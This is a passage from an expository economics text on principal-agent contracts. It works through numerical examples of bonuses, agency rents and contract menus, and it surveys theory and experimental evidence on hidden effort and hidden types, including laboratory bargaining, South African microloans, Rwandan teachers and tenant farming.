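A low-cost supplier, however, is already due a rent of 30 because he can pose as a high-cost one. The buyer can pay him 34 for the order and 40 for good quality, instead of 50 and 20. The supplier then makes the greater effort and still earns 30, while the buyer's gain rises from 24 to 30. The 16 he gives up in the basic price acts as a bond, which he earns back through the larger bonus. A high-cost supplier can't accept these terms, because 34 wouldn't cover his production costs of 50 if the quality turned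 out poor.

The buyer also has more reason to keep high-cost suppliers, because their presence gives low-cost suppliers something to post as a bond. When the greater effort is available, the buyer excludes high-cost suppliers only if more than 63 percent of suppliers are low-cost, instead of 55 percent.

Martimort and colleagues find the same pattern with many types and continuous effort. In their model, effort may cut a seller's fixed cost. If sellers could bear losses, they would all make the first-best effort. If they can't, the most efficient sellers may still make it, because their private knowledge of their costs earns them enough to cover the bond. Less efficient sellers have less to post as a bond, so they get smaller bonuses and make less effort.

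In one simulation, the most efficient 11 percent of sellers make the first-best effort and always achieve the saving. The least efficient seller achieves it only about 14 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if effort alone were hidden. Buyers also order more from inefficient sellers than they would if effort were visible, because these larger orders leave every more efficient seller with more money to put at risk.

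The same reasoning applies to investment. Martimort and colleagues describe a borrower who has a stable project, whose productivity only he knows, and a risky one that needs effort. The lender makes a larger loan for the stable project than it would if he had no other project, because the stable project's profits can back the risky one.

This is consistent with Laffont and Martimort's finding that the rents add up, because the low-cost supplier earns 30 in both versions of the example. In their model he can only work or shirk, and he already works, so the buyer has no further use for the bond. Gottlieb and Moreira's agents can't use a bond when there are only two outcomes, because they deliver nothing on which the principal could base a separate price.

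### Agents who choose the whole range of results

Some agents have finer control over their results than a choice between working and shirking. A sales manager, for example, may be able to aim for steady sales or for a few large deals. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies a penniless agent who can choose any probability distribution over a range of outputs, at a cost that depends on his type. The principal can choose how steeply pay rises with output and which outputs to reward.

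In Liu's example, output lies between 0 and 1/2. An average output of α costs a high-cost agent α² and a low-cost agent (2/3)·α³. The best single contract pays both types about 39 percent of what they produce. The principal does better by offering a choice between 0.108 for an output of 0.232 and 0.149 for an output of 0.421, and paying nothing to agents who fall short of the target they chose. High-cost agents choose the first offer and low-cost agents the second.

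| | Output, single contract | Output, menu | Principal's gain, single contract | Principal's gain, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost agent | 0.197 | 0.232 | 0.119 | 0.124 |
| Low-cost agent | 0.444 | 0.421 | 0.269 | 0.272 |

The first contract pays more per unit, which would normally attract the low-cost agents too. They don't choose it because they can produce much more than 0.232, and the contract pays nothing extra above that level. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the principal can't withhold extra pay over just part of the output range, and Liu notes that Gottlieb and Moreira's single contract is then best again.

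Even when agents have this much control, a menu isn't always better than a single contract. Liu finds that when steady output costs no more than variable output with the same average, as in the example, the principal needs a menu only if it would give high-cost agents the steeper contract with full knowledge of everyone's type.

### Solving the two problems separately

*Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Chade and Swinkels, 2021) works out when it is safe to solve for effort and quality one at a time, in a model where agents are risk-averse, have no limit on their losses, and differ in how hard they find it to work. The first step of the method, called decoupling, is to find the cheapest way to get each type to make each level of effort, as if the principal knew the type. The second is to use those costs to decide how much effort to ask of each type, as if effort were visible.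 The last is to fill in the pay schemes from the first step.

The resulting menu deters double deviations if the effort it specifies rises fast enough with ability. Abler agents find a given task easier, so they must work hard enough that a little more effort would burden them more than it would burden less able agents. Their contracts then provide stronger incentives, and a less able agent who poses as abler gets a contract that induces him to work harder, which he dislikes. Chade and Swinkels show that this condition holds when agents have good enough alternatives elsewhere, among other cases. The published version by Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), under the same title, adds an algorithm for computing and checking the solution.

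The fragile and sturdy projects show what happens when the condition fails. Solving for effort first gives a bonus of 15 to agents with fragile projects and 22.5 to agents with sturdy ones, so the agents whose work matters most get the weaker incentive. The double deviation arose because an agent with a sturdy project who claims to have a fragile one gets the smaller bonus and can shirk. Before offering separate contracts, a designer should work out what each type would do under the other's contract rather than assume that the agent would still work.

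## Setting the bonus when the temptation is unknown

To predict what an agent will do under a contract, the principal needs to know B, p_H and p_L, or at least roughly how they vary between agents. The temptation B is usually the hardest to estimate, because the agent has little reason to reveal it.

### Paying too little and paying too much

Suppose the principal has already spent the 60 and the agent has no money. The smallest bonus that works is 30, but the principal doesn't know that.

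| Bonus | What the agent does | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shirks | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| 29 | shirks | 0.5 × 71 = 35.5 |
| 30 | works | 0.8 × 70 = 56 |
| 40 | works | 0.8 × 60 = 48 |

A bonus that is 1 too low costs the principal 20.5, while one that is 1 too high costs 0.80. The principal would have to overshoot by more than 25 to lose as much as it does by falling 1 short. A bonus of 29 is worse than no bonus, because the principal pays it for every lucky success and gets no extra work.

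This matters for a principal who has only a rough idea of B. If B is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 10, the bonus needed lies between 26.7 and 33.3. A bonus of 33.3 always motivates the agent and yields 53.3, while the average, 30, motivates the agent only half the time and yields 45.5.

Erring upward makes sense only up to a bonus of 37.5. Above that, the principal does better with no bonus at all. If B could be anywhere between 6 and 12, the bonus would have to be 40 to work for every value in that range. That would leave the principal with 48, so the principal should give up on effort and take the 50 available without a bonus.

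### Learning the bonus from outcomes

A principal with many projects can try different bonuses and learn from the results. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study how quickly the principal can learn this way. In each of T rounds, the principal offers a contract to an agent who either works or shirks. The principal knows how likely each outcome is under each action, but not what effort costs the agent, and sees only the outcome. They measure performance by regret, the total by which the principal falls short of what the best single contract would have earned over the same rounds.

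Even when a project has dozens of possible outcomes, each with its own payment, an agent with two actions chooses based only on the gap in average pay between working and shirking. The principal can calculate the cheapest contract that produces any given gap, so the gap is the only number to learn. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the gap is 0.3 times the bonus, so learning one gives the other.

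The principal then draws up a short list of gaps, spaced so that average pay rises by the same small amount from each to the next. If the best gap isn't on the list, the next larger one costs at most that amount more per round, because a larger gap never discourages an agent from working. The principal then picks a gap from the list each round, using a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value.

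Poiani and colleagues prove that regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3), even if agents with different costs arrive in the worst possible order, and that no method can improve on this rate. The average loss per round therefore halves when the number of rounds, T, rises eightfold. If every round has the same cost of effort, regret grows at about √T, and a fourfold rise in T halves the average loss.

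When the cost is fixed, the principal can find the smallest bonus that makes the agent work by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. In the running example, the principal first tries 37.5, the largest bonus that could be worth paying for effort. If the success rate stays closer to 50 percent than to 80, the principal stops paying bonuses. Here the agent works, so the principal tries 18.75, then 28.1, then 32.8, then 30.5. The agent shirks at 18.75 and 28.1 but works at 32.8 and 30.5, so the smallest sufficient bonus is between 28.1 and 30.5.

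Setting the bonus at the midpoint, 29.3, would be a very bad choice, so Poiani and colleagues add a small fraction of the 70.7 the principal would have kept. Adding 2 percent raises the bonus to 30.7, which yields 55.4.

Finding the right bonus by trial takes many projects. With 25 projects at each bonus, a test gives the wrong answer about one time in twenty, so the whole search fails more than one time in five. With 100 at each, the risk is below 1 percent, but the 500 trial projects together earn about 1,400 less than they would with no bonus, and the principal needs about 260 more projects to make that up. A firm that runs ten projects a year would do better to guess and set the bonus generously.

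Learning is far slower when the agent has many possible actions. A small change in any payment may lead the agent to choose a different action, so the principal has to explore combinations of payments instead of a single gap. Zhu and co-authors, cited by Poiani and colleagues, show that regret can then grow almost as fast as T^(1−1/(2m+1)), where m is the number of outcomes. At that rate, with ten outcomes, halving the average loss takes about two million times as many rounds. Their worst cases involve a huge number of actions, and other researchers have found faster methods for agents with only a few.

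### When the agent may have options nobody knows about

Sometimes the principal can't list everything the agent might do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions, suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. This principal judges each contract by its worst possible result. Both parties are risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative. Carroll proves that a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of output, provides the best guarantee.

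The running example shows why, if B is a cost of effort and the 60 is already spent. Suppose the principal knows only that the agent can succeed 80 percent of the time at a cost of 9. With a share of 33.5 percent, this action is worth 26.8 − 9 = 17.8 to the agent, so any other action he prefers must pay him at least 17.8 on average. The principal always receives about twice what the agent does, and therefore gets at least 35.3 on average whatever the agent chooses. Under other contracts, the two sides' earnings are less closely linked, so the guarantee is weaker.

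When the only outcomes are success and failure, and failure pays nothing, every bonus is already a share of output. The theorem then says nothing new about the form of the contract, but Carroll's formula still gives its size. For a known action with cost c and average output p_H·R, the best share is √(c/(p_H·R)), so the bonus is

√(c·R/p_H) = √(9 × 100/0.8) = 33.5,

and the guarantee is (√80 − √9)² = 35.3. The formula doesn't use p_L, which is useful when the principal has never seen the agent shirk.

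Carroll also allows for actions with a private benefit. In that case, c becomes the largest private benefit the principal thinks possible. If the agent might gain more from misbehaving than the good project's average return, which is 80 here, no contract guarantees the principal anything. This happens, for example, when the agent could steal the whole output.

Extra knowledge can make a cautious principal abandon incentives. Suppose the principal also knows that the agent can succeed half the time at no cost. Paying no bonus then guarantees 50, while a bonus of 30 guarantees only 35, because the agent might have a third option that is barely better for him than shirking. If there is no third option, the bonus would have earned 56, so the principal loses 6 by being cautious, which seems like a lot unless unknown options are a real worry.

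Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find that the principal can often do better by drawing the share at random and showing it to the agent before he acts. This can help because an unknown action that is very harmful under one share may do less damage under another. If the principal knows only the good action, drawing the bonus at random between 0 and about 43.5 raises the guarantee from 35.3 to 45.2. If the principal also knows the costless action, randomizing adds nothing. The gain also depends on the agent's options being fixed before the draw.

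Offering a menu of contracts doesn't help the principal in Carroll's model, which is consistent with Gottlieb and Moreira's finding that a single contract is best with two outcomes. Carroll's result requires limited liability, because the principal could otherwise sell the project to the agent.

### Agents who shape what the principal knows

The numbers may be unfavourable because of the agent's own choices. In the model by Garrett and colleagues, described earlier, the agent designs the project before the principal offers a contract. A version with only two actions shows where his extra rent comes from.

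Suppose the success rates stay at 80 and 50 percent, but the agent can choose his cost of working. The principal can always get 50 by paying no bonus, so it will offer a bonus of at most 37.5 to induce effort. The agent therefore sets his cost at 0.3 × 37.5 = 11.25, so that he will work only if the bonus is at least 37.5. His average pay rises from 24 to 30, while his cost rises by only 2.25.

The agent can do better still by adding a middle option that succeeds 65 percent of the time and costs 3.5. The bonus has to be large enough to induce the last step, from 65 to 80 percent, so he gives that step a high cost and the first step a low one. The last step costs 5.6 and still requires a bonus of 37.5, but the total cost of working is now only 9.1. Garrett and colleagues find that each further middle option raises the agent's payoff.

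In *Optimal Technology Design* (2020), a later version of the paper, Garrett and colleagues explain why the two sides might not simply agree on a better project. Developing a project usually takes irreversible investment, so changing the design at the contract stage may cost too much. Their model leaves out the cost of design, which probably makes manipulation look easier than it is.

An agent can also mislead the principal about the project without changing it. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026), the agent decides which of his possible actions to reveal, and the principal believes the list is complete. This principal is more naive than Carroll's, who knows the list may be incomplete. To keep up the pretence, the agent has to produce the results that his claimed actions would produce.

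If nobody can check the agent's costs, he reveals only two actions: doing nothing, which always fails, and working, which he says costs 80. The principal then expects no net gain from his effort, so it is indifferent and pays him the entire return of 80. His actual cost is 9, so he keeps 80 − 9 = 71, the whole first-best surplus.

If the principal can audit costs, the agent must bear any cost he claims, but he can still hide easier options and work wastefully. Deng and Li prove that the agent can always secure at least 1/e (about 37 percent) of the first-best surplus. With two outcomes, the principal never does better than it would with full knowledge, and can do far worse.

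| What the agent does | Cost he bears | Bonus | Principal's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to influence the contract | 9 | 30 | 56 | 15 |
| Makes working more expensive | 11.25 | 37.5 | 50 | 18.8 |
| Adds a middle option | 9.1 | 37.5 | 50 | 20.9 |
| Hides options, costs audited | 21.1 | 63.2 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Hides options, costs not audited | 9 | 100 | 0 | 71 |

The audit is worth 29.4 to the principal, but it lowers the joint gain from 71 to 58.9 because the agent incurs about 12 in unnecessary costs.

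Deng and Li see their model as a warning about learning from repeated dealings with one agent. The binary search above assumes that the agent responds to each bonus as if it were the last. But at a bonus of 32.8, shirking costs him less than 1 per project. If he shirks anyway and the principal settles on 37 instead of 30.7, he gains about 5 on every later project. A principal who plans to experiment should spread the tests over many agents, none of whom expects to benefit from the result.

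### Checking the numbers

Records from agents who were paid a sufficient bonus contain no data on p_L. They show projects succeeding 80 percent of the time, and they would look the same whether shirking led to success half the time or never. To estimate p_L, the firm needs results from agents who had no reason to work, such as those on flat pay. It can use records from before the bonus if the staff and the projects haven't changed. Otherwise it can put a random sample of projects on flat pay.

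Results at a single bonus also show little about B. With p_L at 0.5 and p_H at 0.8, a success rate of 80 percent at a bonus of 40 shows only that B is at most 12. If agents differ in B, the success rate at each bonus shows what share of them are working. A rate of 65 percent, for example, means that half are.

*A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) gives conditions under which one experiment is enough to show how best to improve an existing contract, provided the firm knows how its agents value money. In their slides on the paper, Georgiadis and Powell use the example of a firm that splits its salespeople into two groups and changes the piece rate for one. Without the experiment, the firm would need to know the salespeople's cost of effort and how effort affects sales.

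This approach suits effort that responds gradually to pay. If all agents share the same B and can only work or shirk, a test of 25 against 20 will show no difference, and the firm may wrongly conclude that bonuses don't work. The test bonus has to be large enough to change what the agents do.

The same problem arises when a project keeps disappointing. A good project with a bonus of 29 succeeds half the time, and so does a project that effort cannot improve. The principal can tell them apart by raising the bonus to 37.5 on a random half of its projects. It should raise the bonus after the agents have signed, since a better offer might attract different people. With about 40 projects in each group, it has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 80 percent.

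If the success rate rises, the old bonus was too low. If it doesn't, the principal should stop paying bonuses, but the project may still be worth doing well. A smaller trial at a bonus of 100 can show whether it is, because an agent who keeps the whole return does good work whenever it is efficient. If the rate rises at 100 but not at 37.5, good work is worthwhile but too expensive to induce with a bonus alone, so the principal should look into monitoring or better evidence. If the rate stays at 50 percent even at 100, good work either makes no difference or costs more than it adds.

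## How people respond in laboratory and field tests

The two-action model predicts that agents will work when the bonus is at least B/Δp and shirk when it is smaller. It also predicts that agents will sign any contract at least as good as refusing, and that principals will pay no more than they need to. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets B and the chances of success, and so knows whether a bonus is above the threshold. A researcher studying a real bank doesn't know these numbers, but can randomly vary loan terms and see how repayment responds.

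### Do agents work when the bonus is large enough?

*Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) reports the most direct test of the threshold, an experiment with 754 students at the University of Cologne. Each pair of principal and agent could start a project that returned 26 if it succeeded and 14 if it failed. Working cost the agent 4 and gave the project a five-in-six chance of success, while shirking always led to failure. If the pair made no deal, each got 5. The average joint payoff, after the cost of working, was therefore 20 if the agent worked, 14 if the agent shirked and 10 if there was no deal.

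The two sides took turns making offers until one of them accepted or walked away, and each extra round reduced their earnings by 1 percent. Each pair played once. The smallest bonus that makes work worthwhile is 4/(5/6) = 4.8.

| Agreed contract | Agents who worked | Agents who shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 4.8 or more, no chat | 27 | 5 |
| Smaller bonus, no chat | 1 | 10 |
| Bonus of 4.8 or more, chat allowed | 38 | 3 |
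| Smaller bonus, chat allowed | 0 | 6 |

Of the 73 agents with a sufficient bonus, 65 worked, compared with one of the 17 whose bonus was too small. That is about as close to the incentive condition as one could expect from first-time players. Flannery and Roberts (2019), in *The Effect of Contract Structure and Intentions on Agent Effort*, had principals rank five contracts and likewise found that the vast majority of agents responded to contracts that made high effort worthwhile.

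Hoppe and Schmitz also ran versions in which the contract could simply require the agent to work, which gives a benchmark for what hidden effort costs. In other versions only the principal learned the return, so the agent's pay couldn't depend on it and no bonus was possible. The table shows the share of all pairs that ended up with good work:

| | Effort hidden | Effort enforceable |
|---|---|---|
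| Bonus possible, no chat | 61% | 81% |
| Bonus possible, chat allowed | 81% | 87% |
| No bonus possible, no chat | 6% | 70% |
| No bonus possible, chat allowed | 40% | 65% |

If players are risk-neutral, the model predicts good work in every cell except the two in which effort is hidden and no bonus is possible. The predicted result was the most common one in every cell. When effort was hidden and there was no chat, allowing a bonus raised the share of pairs with good work from 6 to 61 percent.

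Hidden effort still did some harm when a bonus was possible and the players couldn't chat. Of the 18 pairs that failed to get good work, 3 made no deal, 10 agreed on a bonus that was too small and the agent shirked, and 5 agreed on a sufficient bonus but the agent shirked anyway. Most of these failures therefore came from agreeing on a contract rather than from the agent's response to it. Nine of the 47 pairs who could have enforced effort also failed to get it, so hidden effort doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

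When the players could chat, the difference between hidden and enforceable effort was no longer statistically significant. Hoppe and Schmitz think that a principal may doubt whether the agent has understood the incentive, and that the agent can remove the doubt by explaining why he will work. Two students who didn't know the study's purpose read the chats and found such explanations in 75 percent of the conversations that led to good work and in 6 percent of the others. This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the effort, since players who understood the game better may have had more to explain.

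The experiment tests the incentive condition but not the agency rent. Because shirking never succeeded, a shirking agent never collected a bonus by luck. A principal with all the bargaining power could in theory have paid 5 after failure and 9.8 after success, which would have given the agent exactly the 5 he could get by refusing. The rules protected players from losses, but this limit was too low to matter. The results therefore support the claim that hidden effort need not prevent efficient investment when the agent can be paid little enough after failure, but the experiment did not test the case in which he can't.

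### What principals offer and what agents refuse

Principals in Cologne went above the minimum bonus. Without chat, the most common contract under hidden effort paid 7 after failure and 15 after success, a bonus of 8. With chat, it paid 9 and 15, a bonus of 6. A larger bonus is sensible when the principal isn't sure how the agent will respond, and here it added no cost because the pair could lower the pay after failure to compensate.

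Both contracts divide the gain almost equally. After subtracting the agent's effort cost, the contract with 9 and 15 gives each side 11 after success and 5 after failure. The contract with 7 and 15 gives the principal slightly more on average, 10.3 against the agent's 9.7, and leaves both with 7 if the agent shirks. The model predicts equal division between two players with equal bargaining power, so these results can't show whether fairness also mattered.

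Earlier experiments give a better idea, since the principals in them made the offers. Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals’ principles when agents’ actions are hidden*, found that agents tended to choose whatever maximized their expected profit, but that the offers differed from the theoretical prediction. The principals seemed to follow three rules of their own:

- The agent gets at least as much after the better outcome as after the worse one.
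- The agent must not risk a loss.
- The agent's net profit should not exceed the principal's.

The penalty contract in the running example, which pays the agent 6 after success and charges 24 after failure, breaks the second rule. If principals avoid such contracts even when the agent could afford the penalty, the rent can become a problem with rich agents too, because a principal who won't impose a loss is in the same position as one whose agent has no money.

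The third rule would reduce investment further. In the running example with a penniless agent, a principal who only wants to avoid a loss will invest up to B = 7.5, while one who also insists on at least half of the gain will stop at B = 3.75, where the agent's rent reaches 10. Applied this strictly, the rule would halve the range of temptation over which good projects get funded, but nobody has shown that people would do so with other numbers.

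In *Efficient Contracting and Fair Play in a Simple Principal-Agent Experiment*, Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein (2002) let principals try to keep the whole gain from a contract with a rich agent. Principals offered a fixed wage, which could be negative, and a share of the return. A large share with a negative wage in effect sells the project to the agent. Many of the offers gave agents enough reason to choose the right effort, and most agents then did so.

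The participation condition predicted behavior less well. In an earlier version of the paper, Anderhub and colleagues report that agents rejected contracts they considered unfair, and that the effort of those who accepted depended partly on how well the principal had treated them. Most offers were meant to divide the surplus fairly.

An agent who demands a fair share affects investment much less than one who needs a rent. Suppose a rich agent in the running example insists on half of the surplus of 20. The principal can lower the price of the project from 80 to 70 and keep 10, and the investment is still efficient. But if the principal misjudges what the agent will accept and the agent refuses, the full 20 is lost, so a principal who makes the only offer would be unwise to ask for all of it.

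Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose between a revenue-sharing contract, a bonus contract and a contract that relied on trust, and most chose revenue sharing. Revenue sharing may appeal to principals partly because it makes the division of the gain easy to see.

Agents also reject offers when their types are hidden. Cabrales and Charness (2008) had a principal offer one of three menus to a team of two agents of unknown types. The agents often rejected the more lopsided menus. Behaviour settled on one of the more equal menus, and which one depended on what the players would earn after a rejection. Agents then chose from that menu according to their types, much as the theory predicts.

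### Promises when there is no bonus

In the Cologne versions without a bonus, chat raised the share of pairs with good work from 6 to 40 percent. The model can't explain this increase, because chat doesn't change anyone's pay.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had already studied the effect on its own, with students in Santa Barbara and the project that Hoppe and Schmitz later used. They paid the agent a fixed wage of 14. An agent who shirked kept 14 and left the principal with nothing. An agent who worked kept 10, and the principal got 12 five times in six. If the principal refused to take part, each got 5. Selfish agents would shirk, and principals who expected that would refuse.

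| Who could send a message | Principal's and agent's payoff if the principal refuses | Principals who took part | Agents who chose to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 each | 56% | 44% |
| Agent | 5 each | 74% | 67% |
| Principal | 5 each | 67% | 39% |
| Nobody | 7 each | 23% | 25% |
| Agent | 7 each | 47% | 49% |

Each row has 42 to 48 pairs, except the last, which has 49. Messages helped only when they came from agents. Among the agents who could write, 79 percent of those who promised to work did work, compared with 33 percent of the others. Comparing agents by what they promised needs more care than comparing them by whether they could write, because Charness and Dufwenberg decided at random who could write but the agents chose what to write. Agents who meant to work anyway may have been more willing to promise.

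Charness and Dufwenberg explain the pattern by guilt. An agent feels bad about giving the principal less than he thinks the principal expected. If he believes that the principal puts the chance of good work at τ, he thinks the principal expects 10τ, and shirking delivers zero. He then works if

14 − γ·10τ ≤ 10, or γτ ≥ 0.4,

where γ measures how much he minds each dollar of disappointment. A promise raises τ and so makes shirking more painful. In line with this, when agents could send messages and refusal was worth 5, those who worked thought on average that principals had put the chance at 73 percent, and those who shirked thought 45 percent.

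The beliefs could also follow from the choice, because someone who plans to work may assume that others expect it of him. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations and found that changes in expectations couldn't account for the effect of promises. He concludes that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Fear of what the experimenter might think doesn't seem to be the reason either, since other researchers repeated the Santa Barbara experiment double-blind and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original.

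Whichever explanation is right, a dislike of breaking promises works like a reduction in B. In the running example, the principal is willing to fund a penniless agent once B falls from 9 to 7.5. An agent who would feel 1.5 worse for breaking his word could therefore get the project started with a promise and a bonus of 25. But the principal would have to know that the agent felt this way, and this aspect of the agent's type is hidden.

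A designer shouldn't count on generosity alone. In Santa Barbara, 44 percent of agents chose to work for the fixed wage of 14 when no messages were exchanged. In Cologne, where the players had to negotiate the wage, most pairs without chat agreed on much less, most commonly 7, and only 3 of 47 ended up with good work. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as that the Santa Barbara agents chose before knowing whether the principal had taken part. But much of the cooperation seems to have depended on a generous wage that principals rarely agree to when they have a say.

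When the Cologne pairs could chat, they agreed on wages of 10 or more about half of the time, and 8 of the 9 agents who were promised 14 worked. Chat therefore seems to lead principals to pay more and agents to honour the deal.

### Separating selection from effort

Suppose a bank raises its interest rate and more borrowers default. Either the safe borrowers have left (the selection effect) or the same borrowers are behaving differently (the incentive effect). The bank can't tell which from its records, because everyone who accepted the higher rate also has to pay it.

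In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) found a way to break this link. They worked with a large South African lender that made small unsecured loans to working people, typically for four months at about 200 percent annual interest. The median loan was about $150, roughly a third of the borrower's monthly income. In 2003 the lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, and the researchers randomized three things.

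1. The letter offered an interest rate, drawn at random between 3.25 percent a month and the client's normal rate, which was 11.75 percent for most of them. Clients decided whether to apply on the basis of this offer rate.
2. Loan officers assessed each applicant, and decided how much to lend and for how long, without knowing the experimental rates. Only then did the software reveal the contract rate, the one the borrower would actually pay. It was lower than the offer rate in 41 percent of cases and otherwise the same.
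3. After the paperwork was complete, the branch manager told 47 percent of the borrowers that they could keep the low rate on all new loans for a year, as long as they stayed in good standing.

About 5,000 people applied and 4,348 got a loan. Karlan and Zinman isolate selection by comparing borrowers who pay the same low rate but applied at different rates. They isolate effort by comparing borrowers who applied at the same high rate but pay different rates. They measure the effect of the future-loan reward by comparing borrowers with the same offer and contract rates.

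The running example shows how the method identifies the problem. Suppose only effort is hidden, and the agent must repay 75 at the high rate and 70 at the low rate. The agent then works only at the low rate. Suppose instead that only quality is hidden, with equal numbers of the safe and risky projects from earlier, and that the repayment is 110 at the high rate and 100 at the low rate. Safe types then apply only at the low rate.

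| Rate offered | Rate paid | Loans repaid if only effort is hidden | Loans repaid if only quality is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 50% | 50% |
| High | Low | 80% | 50% |
| Low | Low | 80% | 65% |

Without the experiment, the lender would see only the first and last rows, and repayment improves from the first to the last whether the problem is effort or selection. The problem is effort if the surprise group in the middle row repays like the borrowers who were offered the low rate, and selection if it repays like those who pay the high rate. A result in between would point to both.

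The method relies on borrowers not expecting the later rates. Karlan and Zinman checked that neither the decision to apply nor the loan officer's approval was related to those rates, and no approved applicant turned down the loan. Only about 3 percent of those who got a lower rate changed the size of their loan, so there was little risk that larger loans made default more likely and hid the effect of the lower rate on effort.

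### What the loan experiment found

The clearest result is that the promise of cheap future loans reduced default, by between 13 and 21 percent on Karlan and Zinman's three measures. For example, the share of loans that went to collection fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 12 percent. Larger discounts had larger effects. Borrowers had already chosen their loans and signed the contracts when they heard about the discount, so selection can't explain the difference.

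The evidence on the other two comparisons is weaker. A lower contract rate seemed to improve repayment on most measures, but the effect was at best marginally significant. A higher offer rate was associated with more default on every measure, but never significantly. Karlan and Zinman summarize their findings as strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of hidden information.

The strong evidence behind that summary comes entirely from future loans. The share of the debt that was overdue averaged 9 percent. An extra percentage point on the monthly offer rate is associated with an increase of 0.5 percentage points in this share, and an extra point on the contract rate with the same increase. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, so the true selection effect could be anything from about zero to 1.1 points. The current interest rate may therefore affect who borrows just as much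 as it affects how they behave, and the experiment doesn't show that selection is unimportant.

It may also understate selection for other reasons. Everyone in the sample had borrowed before and repaid well, so the lender had probably screened out many of the worst risks. First-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as repeat borrowers. The lender also wrote to 3,000 strangers from a purchased list, but only one of them took out a loan. Karlan and Zinman also point out that people choose a loan partly according to how hard they expect to work to repay it, which could offset or reinforce selection by risk. A zero effect of the offer rate could therefore reflect two opposite effects that cancel out.

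The rates in the experiment were never above the borrower's normal rate. Discounts provide little evidence about Stiglitz and Weiss's argument, which is about what happens when a lender raises the rate to its limit.

It also isn't clear what the borrowers did differently. They may have worked harder, taken fewer risks or cut other spending, or they may have had the money all along and become more willing to hand it over. Karlan and Zinman's model rules out the last possibility by assumption, since their data don't show why a loan went unpaid. The reason may not matter to a bank, but it matters when using these results to judge whether hidden effort ruins projects, because a borrower who refuses to pay may have run the project well.

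For a lender, the findings favour threatening to cancel later projects over charging a lower price today. That threat was the cheapest way to motivate a penniless agent with two projects in sequence. Karlan and Zinman say that their results don't lead directly to a policy, but they explain why it matters whether the problem is hidden quality or hidden effort. Hidden quality is a reason to consider better screening, shared credit records, subsidies or loan guarantees, while hidden effort is a reason to consider rewards for repayment and legal reforms that let lenders collect from defaulters.

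### Teachers, tenants and entrepreneurs

The same two-step method can separate a contract's effect on who applies for a job from its effect on how hard they work. Leaver and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, used it in Rwandan primary schools. Some areas advertised teaching posts with performance pay and others with a fixed wage. Once the teachers had started work, the researchers randomly assigned each school one of the two contracts, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage got performance pay and vice versa.

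By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.20 standard deviations, of which 0.16 came from the effort of the teachers in post and the rest from the effect on recruitment. There was no sign that performance pay had attracted worse teachers. This is a useful check on the loan results because teachers were rewarded for the work itself, not for repaying a debt.

An employer could copy the design by advertising a bonus in some places and a flat wage in others, then unexpectedly offering the bonus to some of the people who came for the flat wage. The new terms should leave people better off than the terms they accepted, or some will leave and spoil the comparison. An employer can also do this only once, because later applicants will have heard about it.

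Burchardi and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard: Experimental Evidence from Tenancy Contracts*, tested how much tenant farmers' effort depends on their share of the crop. They recruited tenants who all agreed to give half of their crop to the landlord, then let a random group keep 75 percent instead. Others kept 50 percent and also received a lump sum, which was fixed for some and depended on chance for others. Because all the tenants had accepted the same terms, selection can't explain any difference between the groups. The lump sums show whether tenants with a larger share produce more simply because they are richer or face more risk.

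Tenants who kept 75 percent of their crop produced about 60 percent more than those who kept half, and they used more inputs and grew riskier crops. Extra income and risk had little effect by themselves, so most of the increase came from the stronger incentive.

Giving the tenant a larger share can raise output and still leave the landlord worse off. Suppose a plot yields 100 when the tenant keeps half, and 160 when the tenant keeps 75 percent. The landlord's income falls from 50 to 40, so the landlord would rather keep the old contract. Output would have to double for the landlord to break even. This is again the problem of the penniless agent. A tenant with savings could pay the landlord 10 or more for the larger share and still come out ahead, unless the extra inputs were very expensive.

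Landlords may turn down such deals for reasons other than their tenants' poverty, such as custom or the difficulty of measuring a harvest, and the experiment doesn't show that poverty is the cause. It does show that a contract can be inefficient and still suit the person who writes it.

Paulson, Townsend and Karaivanov (2006), in *Distinguishing Limited Liability from Moral Hazard in a Model of Entrepreneurship*, compared estimated models, rather than running an experiment, to find which obstacle keeps households in Thailand from starting businesses. In the models, the obstacle was limited liability, moral hazard or both, and they checked which model best fitted the pattern of wealth and business ownership. They found that moral hazard was the main obstacle and rejected limited liability alone as an explanation.

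This is consistent with the running example, where an agent with no money gets funding easily if the principal can see the action. Their conclusion depends more on modelling assumptions than the conclusions of the randomized studies do, because richer households may differ from poorer ones in many other ways that affect who starts a business.

### Why laboratory and field results look different

The results from Cologne and South Africa are less contradictory than they look. Crossing the threshold changed the behaviour of nearly every agent in the Cologne test, while cutting the monthly interest rate by several points barely changed repayment in the South African test.

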